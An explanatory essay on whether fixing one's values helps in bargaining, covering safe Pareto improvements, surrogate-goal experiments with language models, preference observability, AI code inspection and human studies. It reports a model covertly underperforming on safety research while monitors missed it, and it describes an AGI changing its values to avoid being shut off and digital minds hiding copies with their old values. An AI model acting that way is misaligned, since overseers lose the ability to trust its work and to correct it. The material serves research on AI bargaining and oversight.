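Leskelä also concludes that most of these devices are better suited to promises than to threats. The other side often has to help verify a commitment, for example by studying code or paying for the arbitrator. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will gladly do this, but the target of a threat may prefer not to. A kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract obliging him to kill his hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because the target can easily understand them. Narrow commitments are therefore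 a better substitute for a fixed conscience than for a fixed desire for revenge, although the target of a threat could refuse to inspect fixed values too.

### Making disagreement less costly

None of these devices determines who should get what. Rivals who cannot agree on that may still agree on a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves neither side worse off however the original bargaining would have gone.

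In the earlier game, two agents each choose between staying flexible and fixing a demand for $80 out of $100. They could instead agree to take $50 each. But if each is confident that the other will stay flexible, each expects to get $80 by fixing its demand and will turn down the $50. They would have to agree on what would happen without an even split before they could show that it benefits both.

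They could instead try to soften the worst outcome, so that each gets $10 rather than nothing if both demand $80. This can leave both worse off. A clash is now less costly, so in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each fixes its demand 75 per cent of the time instead of 60 and expects $27.50 instead of $32.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a method that avoids this problem. Applied to the $100 game, it would work as follows:

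1. The agents agree to play the game on paper. Each will secretly write "flexible" or "$80", and both bind themselves to the result.
2. Before writing anything, they sell an outsider a certificate that pays $100 if both write "$80" and nothing otherwise. If the outsider thinks this has a 36 per cent chance of happening, the certificate is worth $36 to him. Each agent receives half the price, or $18.
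3. They reveal what they have written. If both have written "$80", they divide the $100 evenly but hand it all to the owner of the certificate. Otherwise they divide it as they would have done in the original game.

The payoffs are now:

| | Rival writes "flexible" | Rival writes "$80" |
|---|---|---|
| Write "flexible" | 68, 68 | 38, 98 |
| Write "$80" | 98, 38 | 18, 18 |

Every payoff is $18 higher than in the original game, so neither agent has a new reason to be tougher or softer. An agent that was confident of getting $80 now expects $98, so it can accept the arrangement without changing its forecast. If both choose at random as before, each expects $50, and they no longer waste any money.

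This depends on the agents playing the paper game as they would have played the original. They must not commit to anything else before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over the agents, and they should not learn the price until they have played, in case they can infer from it what others expect.

The paper also studies methods that need no outsider, including one in which the players pay each other amounts that depend on the result. In tests on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player, these payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Real disputes may not resemble random games, however. Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. For example, the two agents might disagree about how to split the $36. In the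 tests, payments tended to make such disagreements harder to resolve.

A different approach is to keep the original demands and renegotiate only if they clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that do this. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both used renegotiation programs, they would still make these demands, but when the demands clashed they would fight for control without the doomsday device. Two states might similarly agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

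An agent that expects a milder conflict may demand more, as the agents with the $10 consolation did. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to take part only if this does not lead the other side to demand more. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions about agents' beliefs, agents will want to take part, but it is still unclear how far those assumptions can be relaxed.

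### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides how to respond to threats for him. He makes it give as much weight to stopping Alice from burning $100 as to stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making the agent give slightly more weight to the burning.

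Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models behave like this agent. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether the models gave in to both equally often. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. They first asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, they asked the model to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and then to make a decision about the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't reveal that the real threat was harmless, so the model had no reason to take the threat less seriously.

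The three-prompt procedure also had the smallest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for the trained models. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which were much less capable than current ones. The experiments also tested only the target's side, so they do not show whether Alice would trust such an agent enough to change her threat.

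A surrogate goal is a small change of values, but Bob may not need even that. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that his agent only needs a policy of giving in equally often to both kinds of threat. It also warns that strict rules against changing values could make surrogate goals impossible later. Suppose developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve. The system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if both sides would benefit. An agent that had permanently fixed all its values would have the same problem from the start.

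### Who can switch off the machine

A defender of fixed values can reply that these devices only shift the problem to whoever controls them. Suppose a ruler builds a machine that will defend a province at any cost, but keeps a switch that turns it off. A neighbour who wants the province can use threats, bribes or arguments to get the ruler to turn it off. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. Such an institution can still change if those people change their minds, so the ruler's own values are still the weak point.

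The ruler could build the machine without a switch, but then nobody could correct a mistake, and being able to do so was the main reason for preferring a machine to fixed values. The neighbour might also find a way round it. In the $100 example, suppose a machine with no switch vetoes any agreement that gives its owner less than $80. The rival can offer him $80 if he signs a second contract to pay back $30. An owner who cares only about money would rather have $50 than nothing, so he may help the rival get round his own machine. If he hated accepting less than $80 overall, he would refuse.

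The reply is much weaker against a treaty. If two countries share an enforcer and can turn it off only by mutual consent, persuading one ruler isn't enough to turn it off. If both rulers want to end the treaty, they can do so without either breaking a promise. But requiring mutual consent would not preserve a threat, because both sides may want to call it off once it has failed. A ruler who wants an unalterable threat has to ensure that neither he nor his rival can turn off the enforcer, even if they both agree to.

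He might therefore fix one narrow disposition, such as a refusal to turn off the machine, and leave the rest of his values open. He could still change his mind about religion, economics or how to treat his subjects. However, a disposition this narrow would be easy to evade, because he could let an adviser turn off the machine or resign in favour of someone who would. To prevent this, he would have to fix a broader aversion to *anyone* turning it off. That aversion would affect much of how he governed, since it would give him a reason to dismiss sceptical advisers, stay in office and silence people who argue for giving up the province.

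It may also be impossible to fix one disposition without affecting others. The experiments with surrogate goals are mildly encouraging, but the procedure with the fewest side effects rewrote the threats and left the model itself unchanged. If values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in humans, a ruler might have to freeze many of them to be sure of keeping one.

Narrow dispositions can also clash. If two rulers have each become unable to turn off their own machine, and both machines claim the same province, the rulers are as deadlocked as if they had fixed all their values. Partial fixing is more promising when the two sides have already agreed on terms and each worries only that the other will break them. Each ruler could then fix a disposition to keep the treaty as long as the other side does, unless both agree to end it. This disposition would still have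 to cover advisers and successors, but neither ruler would be using it to get a larger share.

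## Whether rivals can tell that values have been fixed

A ruler who has made himself unable to give up a province gains nothing if his neighbours don't know it. They will make the same demands as before, and he will turn down settlements he would once have gladly accepted. His gain depends on observability, meaning how well others can see what he values and whether his values can still change.

*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* assumes that each side sees how tough the other is. In the sealed-bid auction, a seller with a toughness of $10 raised her average gain from $7.03 to $7.40 because buyers who knew about it bid more. If they did not know, they would bid as usual. By the same kind of calculation, she would still ask $6.67 more than before, lose some worthwhile sales, and gain only $6.69 on average. So her toughness pays only if at least about half the buyers know about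 it.

An agent loses the most from a hidden change in its values when its rival would have been generous. If it secretly comes to hate agreeing to less than $80, it loses only $1 by rejecting an offer of $1, but it loses $50 by rejecting an even split.

### Values that nobody can see

Economists have mostly studied observability by asking which preferences last when people with higher material payoffs become more common. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), Ok and Vega-Redondo studied this question for people who meet in small groups. People who care only about their own payoff may lose ground to those who also care how others are doing if group members can see each other's preferences. But if preferences are hidden and there are many groups, a few newcomers with other preferences cannot displace self-interested people in essentially any standard setting.

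The proviso matters because selection depends on how well one does relative to others. If there are only two people, and one pays $5 to make the other $20 poorer, she gains $15 relative to him even if he never knew she was spiteful. But an agent that chose spite as a strategy would judge the result by its original values, and by those it has lost $5 and gained nothing.

Hidden values can also last if people who share them tend to meet each other. Alger and Weibull (2013) find in *Homo Moralis* that a mixture of selfishness and morality is then stable. By morality they mean doing whatever would bring the best payoff if everyone else did the same. Suppose nearly everyone in the restaurant business cheats, and two cheats who become partners earn $10,000 each. A few people are always honest, but nobody can tell who they are. An honest person earns $20,000 with an honest partner and nothing with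 a cheat, so she does better than the cheats only if more than half her partners are honest. Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

This exception doesn't help agents whose toughness is hidden. Two agents that each insist on $80 out of $100 get nothing when they meet, so meeting each other more often makes them poorer.

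### Values that others sometimes see

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a population whose members can have any preferences. Maximising one's own material payoff is stable if nobody can see anyone else's preferences. If everyone can see them, a population is stable only if its members reach efficient outcomes with each other, where no other way of playing would make them all better off.

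The secret handshake argument gives a reason to doubt that visible toughness would lead to permanent deadlock in a large population. Suppose every agent demands $80 from every other, so they all get nothing. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, and who demand $80 from the old agents but $50 from each other. Like the old agents, they get nothing when they meet an old agent, but they get $50 when they meet each other, so they spread. The argument offers less reassurance about two rulers with fixed values, since nobody is waiting to replace them.

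Even a rare glimpse of other people's preferences can be enough to destabilise universal cheating. Suppose everyone in the restaurant business cheats, and in one meeting out of a hundred both partners see each other's preferences perfectly. Newcomers who are honest when they recognise each other, and cheat otherwise, never earn less than $10,000 and occasionally earn $20,000. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if what people see is almost uninformative, outcomes like universal cheating remain stable however often they look. Suppose one person in a thousand is a newcomer, and 60 per cent of newcomers show a certain sign, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. More than 99 per cent of the people who show the sign are still cheats, so trusting them would be foolish. For rivals who want to convince each other, one thorough inspection may be more effective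 than years of watching for vague signs.

### How far visible values can usefully differ

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved a much broader result about values that others can see. In almost every game, and for almost every way an agent's aims might differ from its material payoff, some degree of that difference benefits the agent. Examples include altruism, spite, overconfidence and concern for status.

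One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why it matters whether a rival can tell. Two firms make similar goods at no cost. Each firm's price is $100, minus $1 for every unit it makes and 50 cents for every unit its rival makes. Each makes 40 units, sells them at $40 and earns $1,600. Suppose one firm becomes overconfident and overestimates the price of every unit by $5. If its rival doesn't know this, the overconfident firm makes 42.5 units and earns $1,594. If its rival does know, the rival cuts its output slightly to avoid driving the price down, and the overconfident firm earns $1,607.

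A small bias barely reduces the firm's earnings directly, because the firm was already making close to the most profitable number of units. If the rival knows about the bias, its reaction more than makes up for the loss. With a bias of $1, the firm loses 25 cents if its rival doesn't know and gains $2.42 if it does, so the bias pays even if rivals see it in only a tenth of their dealings. A bias of $5 pays only if they see it in nearly half. With a bias of $20, the firm loses about $46 even if every rival sees it.

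Heifetz and colleagues find that bias in this example survives selection even if the firms see each other's bias with limited error, see it only some of the time, or send signals that cost more the further they are from the truth. They could not extend the general proof to imperfect observation, because such games usually have many equilibria. When both firms can see each other's bias, each settles at a bias of about $5.26 and earns about $1,551, less than it would earn if neither were biased.

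The proof also covers only choices that can vary smoothly, like prices and quantities. A slight change of values may make no difference to a yes-or-no choice. For example, guilt worth $1,000 would not stop a bookkeeper who can gain $15,000 by cheating. Depending on the game, the beneficial change may also be toward kindness rather than toughness. The result is good evidence that agents can benefit from slight, visible changes to their values, or from sending delegates whose aims differ slightly from their own, but it lends little support to adopting a value as extreme as a horror of accepting $79.

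### Toughness that shows only in the demand

Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found opposite results in two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, selection removes all responders committed to rejecting low offers, unless the proposer sees the commitment directly.

Suppose one responder in ten will reject anything under $40, and proposers can't tell which. A proposer keeps $60 by offering $40, but about $89 on average by offering $1, since nine in ten responders accept and leave the proposer $99. Proposers therefore offer $1, and the tough responders get nothing while the others get $1. If more than about 39 per cent of responders were tough, proposers would offer everyone $40. Toughness would then bring no advantage, and tough responders would lose money whenever a proposer tried a lower offer. If proposers can see who is tough, they offer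 $40 to those responders and $1 to the rest.

Poulsen's other game is a two-stage demand game, in which both sides claim a share. Toughness survives in this game, and almost all of the money may be wasted. The two agents that chose whether to fix a demand for $80 were in a similar position. Neither saw the other's choice in advance, but a flexible agent gave way when it met a fixed demand. If an agent can state a demand while the other side can still respond, its values don't need to be visible beforehand, as long as the other side believes the demand. A responder in the ultimatum game can't do this, because the offer comes first.

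### Mimics

An agent with ordinary values can make the same demand as one with fixed values. Suppose some agents, each splitting $100 with a rival, announce that they hate agreeing to less than $80, and some of them are bluffing. A rival that makes a single final offer can offer $80, which every agent will accept, or $1, which only the bluffers will accept. If more than about one in five agents is bluffing, the rival does better by offering $1, and the agents with fixed values get nothing.

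An inspection would have to be very accurate to solve this. If one in ten agents is genuine, and the inspection passes every genuine one, it must catch more than 97 per cent of the bluffers before the rival will offer $80 to those that pass.

In *Evolving to the Impatience Trap*, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2011) study the same difficulty with farmers and sheriffs. A sheriff demands part of a farmer's crop and threatens to punish him later if he doesn't hand it over. The threat works less well on a farmer who cares little about the future, so a sheriff demands less from a farmer he knows is impatient. If the harm a sheriff can do rises with the square root of what he spends on it, a farmer who cares half as much about the next period as about this one faces a quarter of the usual demand. But a patient farmer could pretend to be impatient to get a reputation for it. An impatient farmer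 wouldn't try to build a false reputation of any kind, because doing so takes patience.

Why would evolution favour real impatience if pretending works as well and the pretender can stop whenever he likes? Levine and colleagues answer this by assuming that others learn only at the end of a farmer's life how he behaved, so he has no reason to pretend. His children inherit his impatience, and sheriffs who know whose children they are demand less from them. An agent that rewrites its own values can't offer this kind of evidence, because it has no family history of stubbornness and has just shown that its values can change.

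Deception may not protect wasteful values forever. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin let people develop a costly ability to hide their preferences from less sophisticated opponents. Hiding works in some meetings, and in the rest people see each other's preferences. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable.

### Rivals who do not look

A visible value helps its holder only if rivals notice it and adjust their behaviour. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, allows for agents that take one fixed action whatever they see, so others can't exploit them by adopting new values. If working out the best reply carries even a small penalty, the simple rule of always doing what ordinary self-interested players would do wins in any single game. The secret handshake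 fails too, because recognising one's own kind and treating them differently takes more thought than following the rule. The paper argues that this also undermines Heller and Mohlin's result.

The outcome can be reversed when agents play many different games, because an agent can apply one set of values to all of them instead of incurring a penalty for each separate rule. The paper reports simulations with two games, one in which each player's effort helps the other and one in which it hurts the other. When the penalty for each extra rule was large enough, the players came to care about each other's payoffs, either kindly or spitefully depending on which game was more common and how strong its effects were. The paper acknowledges that the penalty needed for this may look unrealistically large. It also assumes that players can see each other's values, on the grounds that they could learn them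 through repeated dealings, though it accepts that players often have reasons to mislead each other.

This gives an agent that expects many bargains some reason to adopt one general value instead of making a separate commitment for each. But the value is useless against a rival that doesn't inspect anyone. If such a rival always offers an even split, an agent that hates agreeing to less than $80 will get nothing every time.

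### What a rival would have to check

A rival that does look must find out what the agent's values are, whether a copy or a hidden switch could bring back the old ones, and whether the agent still controls the decision. Small doubts about each point can add up. In the $100 example, the rival will offer $80 only if it is at least about 80 per cent sure that the agent would refuse $1. If it is 90 per cent sure of each point and the doubts are independent, it is only 73 per cent sure overall, so it offers $1.

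Miller and his co-authors suggest that an AGI could prove its values by showing others its code. AGIs that wanted to keep the rest of their code private could submit it to a program that reports only their utility functions. They also expect an AGI's actions to reveal much about its values, because hiding them would require it to keep acting against its own interests. But even years of observation are much less informative about an agent that may have recently rewritten itself.

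Reading the code may not be enough either, if advanced AI systems are as hard to interpret as brains. Leskelä suggests that building a system from separate parts that others could examine one at a time might help, but warns that the system could still use a trustworthy part for a dishonest purpose. Leskelä also considers the more hopeful possibility that superhuman systems might learn to rebuild themselves in a simpler form that others can read, if they expected to gain enough from being trusted. In that case, early systems would be poor at making commitments, but later ones would be much better at it.

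Even a rival that can read an agent's present values has to make sure the old ones won't return. Miller and his co-authors illustrate this with a story about an AGI that at first wants only paperclips. Its programmers fear it and could turn it off, so it changes its values to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it makes its code easier for them to read. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to.

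The AGI then worries that its earlier self planted a hidden switch to restore the original values. It has no memory of doing this and remembers not being intelligent enough to do it, but its earlier self could also have planted false memories. It considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that.

If the AGI can't be certain about its own mind, a rival with less access to that mind is unlikely to be certain either. The rival would also have to search outside the agent because, as Leskelä notes, an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before allowing an inspection. A digital mind might leave a copy with its old values on another computer, ready to take over when the bargaining is finished. To rule this out, the rival would have to know about every computer that could run the copy.

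Fixed values also matter only while their holder is in power. A neighbour who is certain that a ruler will never give up a province can still wait for him to die, back someone else for the throne or approach his generals. Spies and diplomats are used to working out who holds power, so that is probably easier to check than what someone wants. But power can change hands overnight, and the neighbour needs to know who will hold it when the threat or promise has to be carried out.

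### People, digital minds and delegates

These checks would be difficult in different ways for a biological person, a digital mind and an AI system that negotiates for someone else.

| | Reading the values | Ruling out a return to the old ones | Confirming who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological person | Very hard without a much better understanding of the brain | Nobody can copy the person, but further treatment might undo the change | Often public, but people die and lose office |
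| Digital mind | Possible in principle, if others can interpret its code | Very hard, because copies are easy to make and hide | Hard if many copies act together |
| AI delegate | Easier if the rival can watch its training | Easy to test the delegate, but the owner may train another | The owner may overrule it |

People have an advantage over AI systems in reading each other. Leskelä points out that humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted for dealing with one another, whereas AI systems trained in different ways by different groups may have much less in common. Humans may also be better at showing honesty. But human signs of sincerity, such as blushing, evolved with ordinary emotions, and nobody knows whether they would reveal a surgically installed value.

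Some chips can prove which code a computer is running. For digital minds, these would help a rival confirm that a known computer is running the version the rival inspected. They would not show what that version wants, or whether a copy is running on an unknown computer. A delegate may be easier to understand, but the rival would then have to watch the delegate's owner as well.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A rival would usually have less access to a model than its developer. It would also need to know more, because an observer can at least measure poor work on a particular task, while the claim that a system's values are fixed covers everything it will ever want.

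### When refusing an inspection gives something away

If inspections became reliable, agents would find it hard to refuse them. Suppose five AI systems would keep a treaty with probabilities of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent, and each can prove its own figure at no cost. Partners who know nothing about a system assume 50 per cent. The two most reliable systems therefore gain by proving their figures, and the average for those that refuse falls to 25 per cent. The system at 50 per cent now gains by proving its figure too, which lowers the average to 12.5 per cent, so the system at 25 per cent does the same. Only the system that will break the treaty still refuses, and its partners can infer this from its refusal.

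Economists call this process unravelling, and it also gave away the weak castle in the example by Miller and his co-authors. It stops early if inspections are expensive or unreliable, or if they expose other secrets. A government might refuse to let a rival read its AI system's code because the code would reveal where its missiles are. The rival then couldn't tell whether the government was protecting its missiles or hiding an intention to cheat.

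In a dispute over shares, stubborn agents have the most to gain from an inspection. Suppose that of ten agents demanding $80, nine have fixed their values and one is bluffing. Without inspections, a rival offers $80 to all of them, including the bluffer. Once the nine prove that their values are fixed, the rival can infer that the one refusing inspection is bluffing, and offers it $1. The bluffer now has a reason to actually fix its values. A rival might try to prevent this by refusing to look at the results, as the target of a threat might, but that becomes difficult if the stubborn agents publish them.

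Inspections could also influence which values agents adopt. Miller and his co-authors expect many AGIs to settle on utility functions that others can easily verify. An aversion to signing for less than $80 is easier to confirm than a commitment to insist on a fair share, which depends on each side's needs and past promises. An agent that wants to convince its rivals may therefore choose the cruder value, even though that value is more likely to work badly in unforeseen situations.

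Rulers with ordinary brains are under less pressure, because nobody expects them to prove what they want. That could change if they were able to hand negotiations to AI delegates that other governments could inspect. A ruler who still negotiated in person would then be turning down a chance to prove his intentions, and his rivals would wonder why.

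## Whether unbending values pay off for people, states and AI agents

Nobody can yet fix a person's values, so no study has directly measured whether doing so benefits them. The closest evidence comes from students held to their demands by a computer, believers who refuse to trade a holy place for money, and leaders with a reputation for madness. AI agents have also begun to choose their own commitments in experiments.

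### Demands that a computer enforced

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested Schelling's idea on 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each student was either a proposer or a responder for all 16 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each pair had €12 to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. The responder set the lowest amount she would accept, and the proposer made his offer without knowing it. In another third, the proposer saw her minimum before making his offer, and the computer enforced it. In the remaining third, both players set minimums at the same time and then saw each other's. The proposer then made his offer, and the computer blocked any deal that gave either player less than their minimum.

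If the students had cared only about money, the proposer could have kept everything or nearly everything in the ordinary game. But when he could see the responder's minimum, she would have demanded €10 and left him with the €2 he would get anyway.

No responder demanded €10, although seven proposers tried to keep at least that much for themselves. Most responders who could commit demanded about half, which was still over €2 more than the minimums responders set in the ordinary game. By the last rounds, responders who could commit were earning about €2.30 more than those who could not.

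Proposers lost almost nothing by this, averaging about €6 in all three games. In the ordinary game they asked for larger shares, but responders often turned them down. By the end, visible commitments had raised the agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points, and almost every pair reached a deal. The responders' extra money therefore came mostly from bargains that would otherwise have failed, whereas the agent that hated agreeing to less than $80 gained only what its rival lost.

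Responders did not get ahead of proposers, however. When only the responder could commit, the two earned about the same over the 16 rounds. (Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more, but their own comparison shows no significant difference.)

Demanding half, or €6, may have been sensible for the responder. If that demand is sure to succeed, a demand for €9 is better only if more than two thirds of proposers accept it, and even a demand for €7 has to succeed more than six times in seven. A demand for €9 leaves the proposer with €3, only €1 more than he gets if they fail to agree, so a proposer who resents it loses little by refusing.

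A simple taste for equal shares does not explain this restraint, because proposers in the ordinary game had almost the same advantage and asked for much more. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity explains it better. A responder who demands only half still leaves the proposer some good options, and the proposer rewards her for that. People may also care about equal power, in which case a modest commitment corrects the responder's weak position without reversing it.

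The third game came closest to a commitment race. A proposer had nothing to gain by committing, because he could wait, see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, whereas a minimum of his own might clash with hers. Proposers committed anyway, and some early demands were incompatible. Demands for more than half became rarer, and by the end almost all proposers and responders demanded €5 or €6.

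This is encouraging, but these students had advantages that agents with fixed values would lack. They could learn over 16 rounds, and a bad commitment affected only one round. They also knew exactly how much there was to divide, and €12 has an obvious halfway point. In Roth's experiments with lottery tickets, where players could propose more than one fair division, up to a third of pairs failed to agree.

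People may not want to bind themselves completely, either. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a demand and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the demand credible, but responders often chose a smaller one. In Fershtman and Gneezy's earlier experiment, players bargained through delegates whose incentives the other side could see, and a delegate helped whichever side sent one. Both results suggest that visible commitment helps in bargaining, but neither experiment required players to change what they wanted.

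### Angry faces

A computer made the students' threats credible. Frank and Hirshleifer thought anger could also make threats credible. If they were right, an angry face should matter most when a threat is hard to believe.

The actress experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe tested this. Proposers played an online ultimatum game for $1. Before making an offer, each received a written demand from the responder and a short video of her face, either angry or neutral. Some read that she would accept no less than 50 cents, which was already believable because people often reject less than half. Others read that she would accept no less than 70 cents, which would mean turning down an even split and getting nothing.

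The angry face raised the average offer when she demanded 70 cents but made no difference when she demanded 50. If the proposers had simply felt intimidated, they would probably have offered more in both cases. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger made the outrageous demand more credible.

But the actress faked the anger on demand, and proposers responded to it anyway. The experiment shows that people treat anger as a sign that a threat is serious, and that they can be wrong.

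It also shows why pretending to be unbending may pay better than being unbending. Suppose an angry face raises a typical offer from 50 cents to 60. Someone who is only pretending takes the offer and gains 10 cents, while someone who truly cannot accept less than 70 cents gets nothing. A higher average offer helps her only if enough proposers offer at least 70 cents. If she would otherwise have accepted a sure 50 cents, at least five in seven proposers would have to offer 70 for her to do as well on average.

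Anger may also be informative partly because it is temporary. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, cites laboratory studies in which displays of anger and emotional volatility won concessions, and evidence from the Cold War's Berlin Crisis that a usually stoic leader's anger can influence a negotiation. An outburst from such a leader suggests that this particular issue matters to him. His rivals would learn much less from it if he were always angry.

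A sign can also be accurate without persuading anyone. Reed and DeScioli report another experiment in which players talked on camera before a prisoner's dilemma. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles looked genuine, but their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to cheat, in which case showing a conscience would have hurt the players who smiled. Other experiments have found that smiles do make partners more likely to cooperate.

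### Values that money cannot move

Some people already hold values that are close to fixed. Psychologists call a value sacred if its holder resists trading it for material benefits. Both ancestral land and secular ideas such as the nation may be sacred in this sense. According to *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, sacred values tend to be very stable and hard for others to influence.

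Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied how people with such values respond to offers. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone read hypothetical peace deals that would create two states. A random third read a basic deal that required a painful compromise. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table gives one deal from each.

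| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
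| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

All the participants opposed these compromises, but only some treated the issue as sacred, meaning they rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees.

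Adding money to the deal made people whose opposition was strong but not absolute less angry and less supportive of violent resistance to the deal, as an economist would expect. It made those who held the issue sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. The pattern was the same when one of the settlers' deals offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money.

Symbolic concessions softened the same people's opposition. A concession from Israel roughly halved the students' odds of intense anger and disgust, and a Palestinian concession cut the settlers' odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so they seem to have mattered for their own sake.

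A rival can win over the agent that hates agreeing to less than $80 by offering $80, but a person with a sacred value becomes more hostile when someone offers him money. This protects him from bribery better than any of the adopted values discussed so far. The rival who got round a machine's veto by arranging a secret repayment of $30 would fail with him.

He does not necessarily end up with more. The settlers who rejected the deal in the table were turning down $100 billion for their country. The concessions that softened opposition were words and renunciations, which may bring no material gain to the side that receives them. One of the students' deals already included a state, and the concession added only an apology and recognition of the right to that state. A rival who understands sacred values may therefore do better by offering respect than money or land.

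Two sides that both hold sacred values may also have more to exchange than two agents with fixed demands for $80. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from 2006. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said his side could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel as a Jewish state. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said if Israel apologised for the events of 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Each was asking for something the other side could give but money could not buy. Ben Israel also thought the Hamas-led government's refusal to recognise Israel had done it great harm, including an international boycott and unpaid wages for its own workers.

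The study measured feelings about imaginary deals. Nobody bargained, so it cannot show whether people with sacred values get better terms, or whether their values would hold however strong the pressure. In earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, people compromised so readily when keeping a value meant an extreme sacrifice that some researchers called such values "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues found no sign of such compromise among people in a real conflict, at least for the sums in the proposed deals.

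Anyone who adopted a sacred value for strategic reasons would also have to consider how it would affect their response to threats. *What Sustains Wars*, a later overview of research on committed fighters, warns that punishments could backfire, as payments could. Enemies who know that threats harden a ruler have less reason to threaten him, but if they do not know this, or have already started a war, he will fight on when a more flexible ruler would have settled.

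### Leaders whom others think mad

Richard Nixon believed that North Vietnam would make peace if it thought him capable of anything, and he called this the "madman theory". Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist, had worked out the logic in a 1959 lecture. He distinguished two ways a blackmailer could seem mad. The blackmailer could seem unpredictable, with at least a 1 per cent chance of doing anything at all, or he could seem consistent and calculating but with strange preferences, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. A ruler with fixed values would be mad in the second way.

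McManus also distinguishes leaders who seem mad about one issue from leaders who seem mad about everything. She argues that a leader does best if others think he has extreme preferences about a single issue and calculates normally about the rest, as long as that issue is the one they are bargaining over. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when his opponents at first believed that his extreme aims were limited to unifying Germans. She contrasts him with Saddam Hussein, whose adversaries thought his preferences were extreme on every issue. McManus offers these cases as illustrations and not as proof, because many other things affected how the crises ended.

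A target's choice shows why the difference matters. Refusing a demand may lead to war, but so may giving in, if the leader then finds another reason to attack. Let *r* be the chance of war if the target refuses, *s* the chance if it gives in, *W* the cost of a war to the target and *C* the cost of meeting the demand. The target should give in only if

(*r* − *s*)*W* > *C*.

Suppose a war would cost it 100 and the concession would cost it 20. The chances in the table are invented.

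| What the target believes about the leader | War if it refuses | War if it gives in | Average saving from giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has ordinary preferences | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| He is extreme about this issue only | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| He is extreme about everything | 70% | 60% | 10 |

The target gives in only to the leader who is extreme about one issue. It fears the last leader most, but resists him because giving in would bring little safety. Fixed values could therefore make a ruler's demands more effective if those values covered only one province and his neighbours could see that limit.

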